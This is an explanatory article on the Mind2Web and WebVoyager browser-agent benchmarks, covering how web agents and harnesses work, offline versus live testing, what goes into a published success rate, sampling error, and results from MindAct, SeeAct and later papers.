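# Mind2Web and WebVoyager: the benchmarks used to compare browser agents

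## How web agents work and how they are tested

A web agent, or browser agent, is a program in which an AI model reads web pages and clicks, types and scrolls to carry out a task a user describes in words. Researchers and companies compare these agents on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with rules for deciding whether an agent succeeded. Two of the most widely used are *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) and *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024). *Mind2Web* has 2,350 tasks that crowdworkers proposed and recorded on 137 real websites, and agents attempt them on saved copies of the pages. *WebVoyager* has 643 tasks on 15 websites, and agents attempt them on the live sites.

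An agent's scores can differ widely between benchmarks. In January 2025 OpenAI released a web agent called Operator and reported in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) that it had a success rate of 87 percent on WebVoyager. A success rate is the share of whole tasks that a grader accepts as complete. Within three months, Xue, Qi and colleagues tested Operator on Online-Mind2Web, their new benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and measured 61 percent (*An Illusion of Progress?*, 2025). Explaining this 26-point gap requires some knowledge of how agents work and how they are scored.

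### One attempt at a task

WebVoyager illustrates its agent with the task of finding the cost of a two-year protection plan for a PS4 on Amazon. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, opens Amazon's site in a browser and takes a screenshot. It draws a numbered box around each link, button and text field, then sends the model the instruction, the screenshot and a short text description of the boxed elements. The model replies with a thought in ordinary language and one action in a fixed format.

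A sensible start would be to type the console's name into the search field and run the search. The harness carries out these actions in the browser, Amazon returns a page of results, and the harness sends the model a new screenshot. The model might then click on a listing and scroll down to the protection plans. Once the price is on the screen, the model issues an "answer" action, which ends the attempt. The WebVoyager agent answered $30.99.

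At step t, the model M receives a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, I), which holds the earlier observations o and actions a, the current observation, and the instruction I. It produces an action aₜ = M(cₜ). The environment E, meaning the browser and the website, then returns the next observation, oₜ₊₁ = E(oₜ, aₜ). The loop runs until the model ends it or the harness reaches its step limit, which He and colleagues set at 15. Their harness departs from the formula by keeping every past thought and action but only the three latest observations, because too many old pages can confuse the model. If an action fails, the harness adds the error message and prompts the model again, which uses up a step.

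Operator runs the same loop on plain screenshots, with a virtual mouse and keyboard. OpenAI trained it to stop and hand over to the user at sensitive points, such as entering login details or solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out). After an attempt, a grader looks at the trajectory, which is the full record of the screenshots, actions and final answer.

### What the model sees

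An observation can take three forms, and *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers all of them. HTML is the code from which the browser builds the page, a tree of nested elements that includes much that visitors never see. The accessibility tree is a leaner version that browsers prepare for screen readers and similar software. Each entry gives an element's role (such as link or button), its text and a few properties. A screenshot is a picture of the page.

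Whatever form the observation takes, the harness has to match a described action, such as "click Add to Cart", to the exact element on the page, a step known as grounding. With text observations, the harness can number the elements. If the page text contains "[1582] Add to Cart", the model writes "click [1582]", which identifies the element exactly. With a bare screenshot, the model must give coordinates.

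HTML describes a page completely, but the HTML of real pages is very long. Deng and colleagues counted an average of 1,135 elements per page in Mind2Web, compared with 28 and 38 in two earlier benchmarks built on simplified sites. A single element can also be long. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) shows a form field for a weight in kilograms that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of accessibility tree. On WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, pages range from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and companies charge for.

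In 2023 the HTML of many web pages did not fit into a model's context window, so Deng and colleagues had a small model pick out the likely elements first. Today the problem is more often that long pages raise costs and distract the model. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) measured about 56,700 input tokens per step with HTML and 6,700 with the accessibility tree, or about 850,000 and 100,000 over a 15-step attempt.

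According to *Building Browser Agents*, the accessibility tree on some sites hides important controls or lists them in a confusing order. Agents that rely on screenshots struggle with dense text, and on text-heavy sites such as Allrecipes and GitHub the screenshot-based WebVoyager agent did no better than a version that read only the accessibility tree. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends choosing the input by task, such as using text from the page code to summarise Wikipedia but screenshots to shop for a laptop case on Amazon, where the code is too bulky.

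The best way to represent a page also depends on the model. When Enomoto and colleagues replaced the accessibility tree with full HTML on 330 WorkArena tasks, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 55.8 to 73.3 percent, while that of the small open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4 to 27.6 percent. GPT-5.1 seems to have used layout information in the HTML to avoid clicking on elements covered by others, whereas gpt-oss-20b more often named elements that did not exist. A harness that suits one model can therefore lower another's score and affect how the models rank.

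### Offline, sandbox and live tests

An offline test runs on saved copies of web pages. The testers record a person doing the task, save the pages that person saw, and ask the agent for the next action on each one. The action counts as correct if it matches the recording. The pages never change, so two groups can run the same test a year apart, and each run is quick. However, the agent cannot explore beyond the saved pages. If the recorded person found a pair of shoes through the menu, an agent that uses the search box is marked wrong, even if the search would have found the same shoes.

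A sandbox test lets an agent explore by hosting working replicas of websites. WebArena (Zhou et al.), for instance, has 812 tasks on replicas of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, with scripts that reset everything to the same starting state. Because the testers run the sites, they can check the database to see whether an order really exists. But a full replica of a modern website takes so much work that a sandbox holds only a handful, which limits the range of sites it can test.

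A live test runs the agent on real websites as they are that day. It can cover any number of sites, with all their date pickers, pop-ups and cookie banners, but two runs of the same test can differ, for reasons set out in *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026). Sites change and drop features, and tasks with fixed dates expire. The same site may show different content by country or by hour, and a CAPTCHA may block one run and not the next. Hongliang He and colleagues knew of such problems when they chose live sites for WebVoyager, and accepted them because real use has them too.

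Both of Operator's figures come from live tests, so the kind of test cannot explain the gap between them.

### The parts of a published score

A success rate usually appears next to a model's name, but it also depends on the harness, the task list, the step limit, the judge and which tasks were removed.

Anthropic writes that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Anthropic's own. For web agents, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports results on Online-Mind2Web with two harnesses, Browser-Use and SeeAct. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Cost varied far more than accuracy. The whole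 benchmark cost $171 to run with GPT-5 in SeeAct and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, but their scores were two points apart.

The harness also includes the instructions given to the agent. The WebVoyager agent had an action for jumping to a search engine when it got stuck. Xue and colleagues started each task at a set web address and told agents not to use Google Search, because they wanted to measure navigation.

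A benchmark's difficulty depends on its tasks. OpenAI said that most WebVoyager tasks "are relatively simple" and reported in the same announcement that the agent it tested on WebVoyager scored 58.1 percent on WebArena.

The step limit sets how many steps an agent may take before an unfinished attempt counts as a failure. On WebVoyager, He et al. allowed 15 steps. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), the technical note behind Operator's scores, gives a maximum of 200. OpenAI found that success rates rose with the number of steps on OSWorld, a test of general computer use, so scores obtained under different limits partly reflect those limits.

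A judge reads the trajectory and decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person or an AI model. Xue and colleagues had at least two people grade every attempt, with a third to settle disagreements. OpenAI's run of WebVoyager used an automatic judge, an AI model that costs a fraction as much as human graders. Testers check an automatic judge by its agreement rate, the share of tasks on which it and human graders give the same verdict. Hongliang He and colleagues reported 85.3 percent for theirs. The effect of the remaining errors on the score depends on their direction. If a judge disagrees with people on 15 tasks in 100, wrongly passing eight and wrongly failing seven raises the score by one point, while wrongly passing 13 and wrongly failing two raises it by 11.

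Finally, testers drop tasks they consider broken or impossible before they compute the success rate. This is reasonable, since no agent can book a hotel for a date in the past, but it lets testers decide which failures count. OpenAI removed 35 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks. An agent that completes 500 of the 643 tasks scores 77.8 percent. If all 35 removed tasks were among its failures, its score would rise to 82.2 percent. OpenAI warned that results "may not be directly comparable" because different groups had removed different tasks.

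### Sampling error

Even with all six parts fixed, a score carries some luck, because the tasks on the list are a sample of all the tasks that the testers might have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool of questions and gives the standard error of a pass-or-fail score as

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks. For an agent that completes 30 percent of 300 tasks, that is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 300), or about 2.6 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 25 to 35 percent.

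Four of the six agents that Xue and colleagues tested fall inside that range, at 30.7, 30.0, 29.0 and 28.0 percent, so the order among those four means very little. Operator's two scores differ by much more than chance in the choice of tasks would explain. It scored 87 percent on the 608 tasks that OpenAI kept, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, and 61 percent on 300 tasks, with a standard error of 2.8 points. The difference is 26 points, with a standard error of roughly three.

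An agent's results also vary from one run to the next. OpenAI ran Operator ten times on each of a few tasks, and it found a soda deal at Target nine times but a suitable townhouse on Redfin only three times. When testers run each task once, Miller's formula already accounts for this variation.

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, but WebVoyager has more than 40 tasks on each of its 15 sites, so one site redesign can spoil a whole group at once. Miller gives a correction for grouped questions, which made the standard error three times as large on one reading-comprehension test.

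The formula also leaves out the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Online-Mind2Web had the lowest agreement of nine benchmarks, at 0.151. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 0.004 to 0.577, because the data cover only two harnesses and 13 models. With the same harnesses and an unlimited number of similar tasks, the projected reliability of the model ranking rises only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete pairs of model and harness were much more reliable, at 0.935 or higher on every benchmark. An Online-Mind2Web score is therefore much more useful for comparing finished products than for comparing the models inside them.

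## Mind2Web (2023): recorded tasks from 137 websites

Mind2Web, the older of the two benchmarks, is an offline test. Deng and colleagues at Ohio State University made it for what they called a generalist agent, one that can carry out ordinary requests on any website, including sites it has never seen. Training or testing such an agent requires many real websites and tasks worded the way a user would word them. According to the team, no dataset in 2023 had both.

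### Earlier datasets

Deng and colleagues compared Mind2Web with six earlier collections. A dash means that they gave no figure.

| Dataset | Environment | Elements per page | Tasks | Instructions | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | 100 simplified mobile websites | 28 | 100 | steps | 3.6 |
| WebShop | 1 simplified shopping site | 38 | 12,000 products | goal | 11.3 |
| RUSS | 22 real websites | 801 | 80 | both | 5.4 |
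| PixelHelp | 4 mobile apps | – | 187 | both | – |
| META-GUI | 11 mobile apps | 79 | 1,125 dialogues | goal | 4.3 |
| MoTIF | 125 mobile apps | 188 | 756 | both | 4.4 |
| Mind2Web | 137 real websites | 1,135 | 2,350 | goal | 7.3 |

MiniWoB++ and WebShop use simplified websites. RUSS uses real websites, but it has only 80 tasks on 22 sites. PixelHelp, META-GUI and MoTIF cover mobile apps, which usually have fewer functions than full websites.

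Mind2Web's instructions also state only a goal, such as "What is the weather for New York tomorrow?", so the agent has to work out the steps as well as find each element. In a dataset with step-by-step instructions, the user would tell the agent to type New York into the location field, press the search button and open the tab for tomorrow, and the agent would only have to find each element.

### Collecting the tasks

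Deng and colleagues divided five broad domains of websites (travel, shopping, service, entertainment and information) into 31 narrower ones. In each, they picked three to five sites by popularity in the United States, using rankings from Similarweb, a traffic-measurement firm. They kept only sites that their recording tool could open without trouble, so sites that block automated browsers are probably missing. The team acknowledged that the selected sites are mostly in English and aimed at American users.

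Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then proposed the tasks. They needed at least 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate above 98 percent, and had to take a qualification test. A worker chose a website, read a short description of it and ten sample tasks, and proposed up to five new ones. The team picked the samples at random from 50 that ChatGPT had written for each site. Some samples were flawed, such as one that asked for a one-way flight with a return date. They were meant only as inspiration, so the team told workers not to copy them and rejected proposals that were too similar. Once a site had about 20 tasks, the team stopped showing it to workers, which kept popular sites from crowding out the rest.

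Each worker then demonstrated the tasks in a tool built on Playwright, a software library for controlling a browser. The worker practised without recording, closed any pop-ups and cleared any CAPTCHAs, then returned to the homepage and recorded the task. For each step, the worker clicked on an element, and the tool highlighted it but blocked the click. The worker then chose an operation in a second window, and the tool carried it out in the browser.

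One of the operations workers could choose was "Click (Fake)", which the tool recorded as an ordinary click but did not perform. Workers used it when a real click would have posted a comment or booked an appointment. The final dataset counts hovering and pressing Enter as clicks, so it has three operations: Click, Type and Select Option.

Workers earned five cents for each round of proposals and 80 cents for each approved demonstration, rates meant to come to about $10.10 an hour. Payments for the demonstrations in the final set of tasks came to less than $2,000.

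Finally, the team checked every demonstration and dropped 61 of the 2,411 tasks. In the remaining 2,350, they reworded 390 descriptions to fit the recorded actions and cut unnecessary steps from 187 recordings.

Cleaning the data this way makes the test easier in some ways than real browsing. An agent tested on Mind2Web never has to dismiss a cookie banner or get past a CAPTCHA. In about one task in six, the wording also matches the recorded actions more closely than the worker's original request did.

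### What one record holds

A record has three parts: the task description, the list of actions and the saved pages. One task is to compare fare types for one adult flying from Springfield, Illinois, to Austin, Texas, on April 29, 2023. Its first four recorded actions are:

1. Type "SPRINGFIELD" in the field for the departure city.
2. Click on "Springfield, IL, US (SPI)" in the list that appears.
3. Type "AUSTIN" in the field for the destination.
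4. Click on the Austin airport in the list.

Each action pairs a target element with an operation, and the Type and Select Option operations also include a value. Mind2Web provides a self-contained copy of each page's HTML, a snapshot of its element tree with layout and style information, a log of the network traffic, and a trace of the whole session. Deng and colleagues included the traffic so that later researchers could replay parts of a site, but their own test uses only the saved pages.

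The saved pages date from 2023, so in the test the flight on April 29 is still on offer.

### Splits and metrics

The 2,350 tasks are divided into a training set of 1,009 and three test splits. The 252 cross-task tasks are new tasks on websites that also appear in the training set. The 177 cross-website tasks use websites absent from the training set, but in domains it covers, such as travel. The 912 cross-domain tasks are all the tasks from two of the five broad domains, information and service, which the training set excludes.

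Deng and colleagues score an agent with four metrics. Element accuracy is the share of steps where the agent picks an acceptable element. More than one can be acceptable, because a button often contains a text label and clicking either does the same thing. The scoring script finds the nearest clickable element at or above the recorded one in the HTML tree, then accepts that element and every visible element inside it. They checked 100 such cases by hand and found the rule sound.

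Operation F1 measures how far the predicted operation and its value overlap with the recorded ones. If P is the set of words in the prediction and R the set in the recording, then

F1 = 2 |P ∩ R| / ( |P| + |R| )

If the recording has "TYPE New York" and the agent returns "TYPE York", two words match, out of two in the prediction and three in the recording. F1 is therefore (2 × 2)/(2 + 3), or 0.8. For a click, F1 is either 1 or 0.

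A step succeeds if the agent selects an acceptable element and F1 equals 1. The script computes the step success rate as the share of successful steps in each task, averaged over tasks, so a task with three steps counts as much as one with 15. The success rate is the share of tasks in which every step succeeds. A task with six of seven steps right counts as 86 percent in the step success rate and as a failure in the success rate.

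At each step the agent receives the recorded list of earlier actions, even if its own choices were different. If it picks the wrong airport at step two, the page for step three still shows the right one, which makes the step success rate more forgiving than real use. But the offline test rejects other routes to the goal, and Deng and colleagues acknowledged that this produces false failures. A success rate on the offline splits is therefore the share of tasks in which the agent would have followed one person's recorded path from start to finish.

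The number of false failures is hard to determine. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that success rate and element accuracy rose by an average of 8 percent after corrections for several limits of the scoring. The developers were scoring their own agent, so they had a reason to look for undeserved failures. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) describes another remedy, adding alternative valid actions to the dataset. *WebCanvas* (2024) drops the recorded actions and checks on live sites whether the agent reaches certain intermediate states.

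### MindAct, the first agent

Deng and colleagues also built an agent, MindAct, to show what 2023 models could do on their benchmark. Simple cleaning rules first cut the average page by about half, to 580 elements. MindAct then works in two stages.

In the first stage, DeBERTa ranks the elements. With 86 million parameters, it is small enough to run on every element of a page. For each element, it takes as input the task, the earlier actions and a short text with the element's type, wording, main attributes, and parent and child elements. It returns a score for how likely the element is to be the next target. The team trained it on the recorded targets as positive examples and random elements from the same pages as negative ones. MindAct keeps the 50 highest-scoring elements.

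In the second stage, a large model chooses among the candidates from the first stage by multiple choice. In one example, the task is to rent a minivan in Brooklyn from April 5 to April 8 for a renter aged 22, and the agent has already entered Brooklyn. The model is given a trimmed excerpt of the page and a question with options such as a "Buy A Car" menu, a link to fleet management, a button with the current pick-up date, and "None of the above". The correct answer is the date button, and the model also outputs the operation, Click.

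Each question offers up to five elements, so 50 candidates require ten questions. The elements chosen in the first round go into new questions, and the rounds continue until one element remains or the model has rejected them all. If the model picks an element in every question, a single step takes 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 questions.

The multiple-choice format accounts for much of MindAct's performance. The small version of Flan-T5, an open model from Google, had a step success rate of 41.0 percent on the cross-task split with this format, and 17.5 percent when it had to write out the target element itself.

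The ranking stage placed the right element among its top 50 on 88.9 percent of cross-task steps, 85.3 percent of cross-website steps and 85.7 percent of cross-domain steps. No large model could have succeeded on the remaining 11 to 15 percent of steps, because the right element was not among its options.

Later papers disagree about whether the ranker's benefits outweigh this drawback. Kil, Song and colleagues (2024) gave the small Flan-T5 the whole page in *Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation*, and its element accuracy fell from 42.0 to 38.6 percent. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) reports that the ranker made performance significantly worse. Both results may be right, since Enomoto and colleagues found that full HTML helped a strong model and hurt a small one on WorkArena.

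The table gives the results of MindAct with five models, in percent. Each cell lists the cross-task, cross-website and cross-domain splits in that order.

| Large model in MindAct | Step success rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 base | 41.0 / 29.5 / 31.6 | 4.0 / 1.7 / 1.6 |
| Flan-T5 large | 50.3 / 35.3 / 37.3 | 7.1 / 1.1 / 2.7 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 52.0 / 38.9 / 39.6 | 5.2 / 5.1 / 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4 / 16.2 / 18.6 | 0.8 / 0.6 / 1.0 |
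| GPT-4 | 36.2 / 30.1 / 26.4 | 2.0 / 2.0 / 2.0 |

The best step success rate was 52.0 percent on familiar websites and about 39 percent on new ones. Results were similar for new sites in familiar domains (cross-website) and sites in new domains (cross-domain), which suggests that the difficulty lies much more in an unfamiliar site's design than in its subject.

The comparison between Flan-T5 and the two OpenAI models is uneven. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 on the 1,009 training tasks, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 saw only three examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 often chose "None of the above", apparently because no single page let it finish the task. Because GPT-4 was expensive, the team ran it on only 50 tasks per split and gave it ten candidates per step, where the other models had 50. Its success rate of 2.0 percent is therefore one task out of 50. On the same 50 cross-website tasks,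 Flan-T5 XL had a step success rate of 33.3 percent and GPT-4 had 30.1 percent, a much smaller gap than in the table.

The other models' success rates are also based on few successful tasks. On the cross-task split, Flan-T5 large completed 18 of 252 tasks (7.1 percent) and the bigger XL version completed 13 (5.2 percent), a difference that could easily be luck.

### From steps to whole tasks

The average Mind2Web task has 7.3 actions. If every task had that length, and every step succeeded with the same probability of 0.52 whatever happened on the others, the share of whole tasks completed would be

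0.52^7.3 ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 percent. That is about two of the 252 cross-task tasks. Flan-T5 XL completed 13.

The assumptions are wrong because tasks differ in length. If half of them took three steps and the other half 11, the average would be seven. An agent that gets each step right 52 percent of the time would complete 14 percent of the short tasks and less than 0.1 percent of the long ones, or about 7 percent overall. If all tasks took seven steps, it would complete 1 percent.

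Differences in difficulty between tasks have the same effect. If an agent gets 80 percent of steps right on one half of the tasks and 24 percent on the other, its average is still 52 percent. But at 7.3 steps per task, it completes nearly 10 percent of all tasks, almost all of them in the easier half. Both examples are exaggerated, and much smaller differences would be enough to produce a completion rate of 5.2 percent.

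The success rate therefore depends heavily on a minority of short or easy tasks, so two agents with the same average step success rate can complete quite different numbers of tasks. The same calculation also shows how far the agents of 2023 were from being useful on this test. If every step were equally hard and every task equally long, an agent would need a step success rate of about 91 percent to complete half of the tasks.

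### How papers of 2023 and 2024 used the splits

The offline splits suited research groups because a run needed no browser or human graders, and the MindAct results gave new methods a baseline. Some groups also used the training set. *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (2023), for example, describes a model fine-tuned on it. Experiments usually kept the large model fixed and changed its input.

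*Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) kept GPT-3.5 but showed it five elements per page instead of MindAct's 50, and let it write its answer directly. The prompt also included complete example tasks, from the first page to the last action, chosen by searching the training set for similar tasks.

The first change alone raised the cross-task step success rate from 17.4 to 25.2 percent, although the list included the right element on only 53 percent of steps, down from 86. For this model, a long list did more harm than leaving out the right element more often. All three changes together raised the step success rate to 30.6 percent. On the cross-domain split, searching for similar examples added only 0.2 points, presumably because the training set contained nothing similar. The cross-task success rate rose from 0.8 to 2.4 percent, or from two tasks to six.

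Kil and colleagues kept MindAct's two stages and the small Flan-T5 but improved the description of each element. A drop-down menu may be far from its label in the HTML but next to it on the screen, so they added the text and appearance of each element's five nearest on-screen neighbours to its description. The ranker then put the right element first on 38.4 percent of steps, up from 25.4, and the cross-task step success rate rose from 41.1 to 46.0 percent. They did not include the success rate on whole tasks in their results tables.

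In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a model extract reusable routines, such as searching for a product on Amazon, from the training tasks and added them to the prompt. With GPT-4, the step success rate on the cross-task split was 45.1 percent, compared with 36.2 percent for MindAct, and the task success rate was 4.8 percent, compared with 2.0 percent. A second version, which learned routines from its own attempts on the test tasks, did slightly worse than the first on that split but worked on all three.

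| Method | Large model | Step success rate | Cross-task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct, Deng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 17.4 / 16.2 / 18.6 | 0.8 |
| Synapse, Zheng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 30.6 / 24.2 / 26.4 | 2.4 |
| MindAct, as rerun by Kil and colleagues | Flan-T5 base | 41.1 / 30.0 / 31.0 | not given |
| Dual-VCR, Kil and colleagues | Flan-T5 base | 46.0 / 32.5 / 32.5 | not given |
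| MindAct, Deng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 36.2 / 30.1 / 26.4 | 2.0 |
| Workflow memory (second version), Wang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 43.6 / 33.9 / 35.5 | 4.0 |

A baseline can become misleading when one paper copies it from another, as in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. They took their figures for MindAct with GPT-4 from the original paper, which used 50 tasks per split. Their own 4.8 percent cannot come from 50 tasks, since each task would count for 2 percent. It fits 12 tasks out of 252, which they compare with one out of 50.

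The paper's cross-domain results also contain an error. The row for MindAct with GPT-4 gives a step success rate of 18.6 percent, but all four figures in that row match those Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5. They reported 26.4 percent for GPT-4. With the correct baseline, the method's gain falls from 14.0–16.9 points to 6.2–9.1. The method still performs better than MindAct, but the results give much less support to the paper's claim that its advantage grows as the test moves further from the training data.

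### Papers of 2025 and 2026

These results are out of date as a measure of what web agents can do, but researchers still report scores on the offline splits, especially in work on agent memory. *ReasoningBank* (2025) and *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree* (2026) give results for all three splits. Other work, such as *Mano Technical Report* (2025), uses Multimodal-Mind2Web, a version with a screenshot for each step.

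In *Bel* (November 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues have a model propose several actions per step without retraining it. They draw each action on the screenshot where it would land, and a second model judges which is right. With one small model, this raised the average step success rate across the three splits of Multimodal-Mind2Web from 38.0 to 50.8 percent.

Some recent papers put little weight on Mind2Web. El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) call it a secondary evaluation in *SKILL.nb*. Their system saves successful procedures as notebooks that mix code with written instructions. Its step success rates were 45.0, 38.1 and 39.7 percent, and its success rates were 4.7, 4.1 and 1.9 percent, hardly better than MindAct's in 2023. Yet it completed 53.7 percent of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified, a version of the WebArena sandbox test.

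The two tests have different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. But if a system completes half of the tasks on working websites and fails 95 percent of Mind2Web's, the scoring is a more likely cause than a lack of ability. Mind2Web requires the system to match one recorded path at every step, while the sandbox test accepts any path that completes the task. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), which also uses the splits, distinguishes matching a recorded path from completing a task in a live browser.

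A model with a high step success rate can still fail most whole tasks. In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 213,000 web steps, including Mind2Web's training set. Its step success rates were 50.4, 44.5 and 48.1 percent. After further training on WebArena tasks, it completed 13.6 percent of the 174 WebArena tasks in their test.

Scores from different years also reflect different test methods. Gan and colleagues report clearly higher figures than MindAct's 38.9 percent for new websites and 39.6 percent for new domains, but they show the model at most 64 elements per step, always including the right one, with the wrong ones chosen at random. MindAct had to find the right element first and then pick it out from 49 others that its ranker also rated as likely. Gan and colleagues also leave out 372 of the 6,418 test steps, on which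 the right element did not fit into their screenshot. They give results with those steps counted as failures too, and treat other groups' scores as reference points only.

Papers also differ in how they average scores. *SkillLens* (2026) averages over steps, while the original script averages over tasks. If an agent gets both steps right in a two-step task and four of the ten steps right in another, its step success rate is 70 percent averaged over tasks and 50 percent averaged over steps. El Hattami and colleagues use one method for element accuracy and the other for step success rate.

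They also say they reran all the older methods in one harness. But nine of their 12 figures for workflow memory match, to the decimal, those Wang and colleagues published in 2024. A fresh run would be unlikely to reproduce them so exactly, so at least part of that row probably comes from the older paper.

The largest change is in *Beyond Domains* (2026), which keeps the names of the three splits but uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether the agent completed the task. Its judgments match people's about 85 percent of the time. The resulting success rate is not comparable to the offline one, even though the tasks are the same.

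Mind2Web's recordings also serve as training material for agents on live websites. *TeleTune* (2026) describes a system that learns general skills from the training tasks and applies them on Online-Mind2Web, the live test by Xue and colleagues. The prompt gives the agent several recorded paths with the caution "Use the reference only as hints; the live site may differ."

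## SeeAct (2024): Mind2Web tasks tried on live websites

Offline scoring treats an agent's departures from one recorded path as errors, but some of them may be good ways to finish the task. To find out how much this matters, Zheng, Gou and colleagues built an agent named SeeAct and tested it on Mind2Web tasks, using both saved pages and live websites (*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, 2024). Three of the five authors had also worked on Mind2Web.

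### Several correct paths, one recording

Deng and colleagues acknowledged that their offline test fails agents for taking other routes, and suggested live tests with human help.

In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the worker who recorded the task clicked "More" and then, on the next page, "Natural products database". GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that can read images, instead chose a "Natural products information" link on the first page, which led directly to the target page. Offline evaluation counts this as an error because it differs from the recorded click.

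The order of steps causes the same problem. Suppose a task consists of setting three filters, for size, colour and price, in any order. There are six correct orders, and the recording has one of them. Now take an agent that makes no mistakes and picks at random among the filters it has yet to set. The script supplies the recorded history at each step, so the agent's chance of matching the recording is 1/3 at the first step, 1/2 at the second and 1 at the third. Its scores would be:

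step success rate = (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.61

success rate = 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 ≈ 0.17

A faultless agent would appear to get four steps in ten wrong and to fail five tasks in six.

The best evidence on real tasks comes from *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, in which researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence ran a modified SeeAct on 90 Mind2Web tasks. They sorted by hand the errors that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made on unfamiliar websites. Of these, 39.2 percent were reasonable actions missing from the recording, such as opening the Nike brand page instead of the "Shoes" category to buy Nike shoes. Another 11.4 percent came from using filters differently or in another order. Only 21.5 percent were real reasoning failures. Most of the rest were mix-ups between similar elements, and 7.6 percent looked like mistakes in Mind2Web.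 The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 79 errors, so they are rough.

The same researchers then changed the scoring to accept steps that an agent could swap without harm, and scores rose by up to 8.3 percent. This fixes only part of the problem, because they took the alternatives from other steps of the same recording, so the Nike brand page would still count as an error.

### Planning from a screenshot

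SeeAct splits each step into planning and grounding. For planning, GPT-4V receives the task, the list of earlier actions and a screenshot, but no HTML. It is prompted to imitate a person browsing: identify the page, review the earlier actions, check what is already filled in and then describe the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a rental site.

A screenshot takes far fewer tokens than the HTML of the same page. Zheng and colleagues show a page with 423 elements whose HTML would take 186,490 tokens, compared with 1,445 for the screenshot. To test screenshots as input on Mind2Web, they matched each saved page with its screenshot and published the result as *Multimodal-Mind2Web*, which has 7,775 training steps and 6,418 test steps. People checked the screenshots in the test splits, but some in the training set may show pages that did not load properly.

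In the grounding stage, a simple program can extract the operation and any text to type from GPT-4V's answer, so the hard part is finding the element to act on. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways to find it.

In the element attributes method, GPT-4V also states the element's type and the words on it, and a program searches the page for a match. If several elements match, the model chooses among them. The method fails when an element has no text, or when its label belongs to a neighbouring element.

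With textual choices, MindAct's ranker picks the candidate elements, and GPT-4V gets them as multiple-choice questions with up to 17 options each, written as short pieces of HTML. When a page has identical elements, such as three "Schedule" buttons, their options look the same, and the model tends to choose the first.

With image annotation, the program marks the candidates in the screenshot with labelled boxes, as the WebVoyager agent's harness does, and GPT-4V answers with a label.

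As an upper bound, a person read GPT-4V's description and picked the element it meant. This method, which the paper calls oracle grounding, measures how good the plans are when they are carried out without errors.

### Step success rates

The table gives step success rates in percent from the first version of the paper (January 2024). Zheng and colleagues had a limited quota for GPT-4V, so they tested 30 tasks from each split. The first two rows are text-only models run in MindAct.

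| Agent | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned | 52.5 | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4 | 31.7 | 27.0 | 29.7 |
| SeeAct, element attributes | 4.7 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| SeeAct, image annotation | 13.0 | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| SeeAct, textual choices | 40.6 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| SeeAct, human grounding | 65.7 | 70.0 | 62.1 |

When a person did the grounding, GPT-4V's plan was right on about two thirds of the steps. Accuracy was 21 to 28 percentage points lower with textual choices, the best automatic grounding method. Some of that gap arose because the ranker left out the right element, while a person could pick any element on the page.

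SeeAct with textual choices did about as well on new websites as on those in Mind2Web's training tasks, while Flan-T5 XL scored 12 to 13 points lower on the new ones. This drop is unsurprising, since only Flan-T5 XL had trained on those tasks.

Image annotation did badly. From a sample of 100 predicted actions, Zheng and colleagues traced 53 percent of the errors to the plan, partly because the boxes and labels covered parts of a crowded page. In 21 percent, GPT-4V invented a box for an element that had none, and in 18 percent it gave another element's label. In the revised version of the paper, number labels in the bottom-left corner gave a step success rate of 24.3 percent, compared with 17.2 percent for single letters in the same place.

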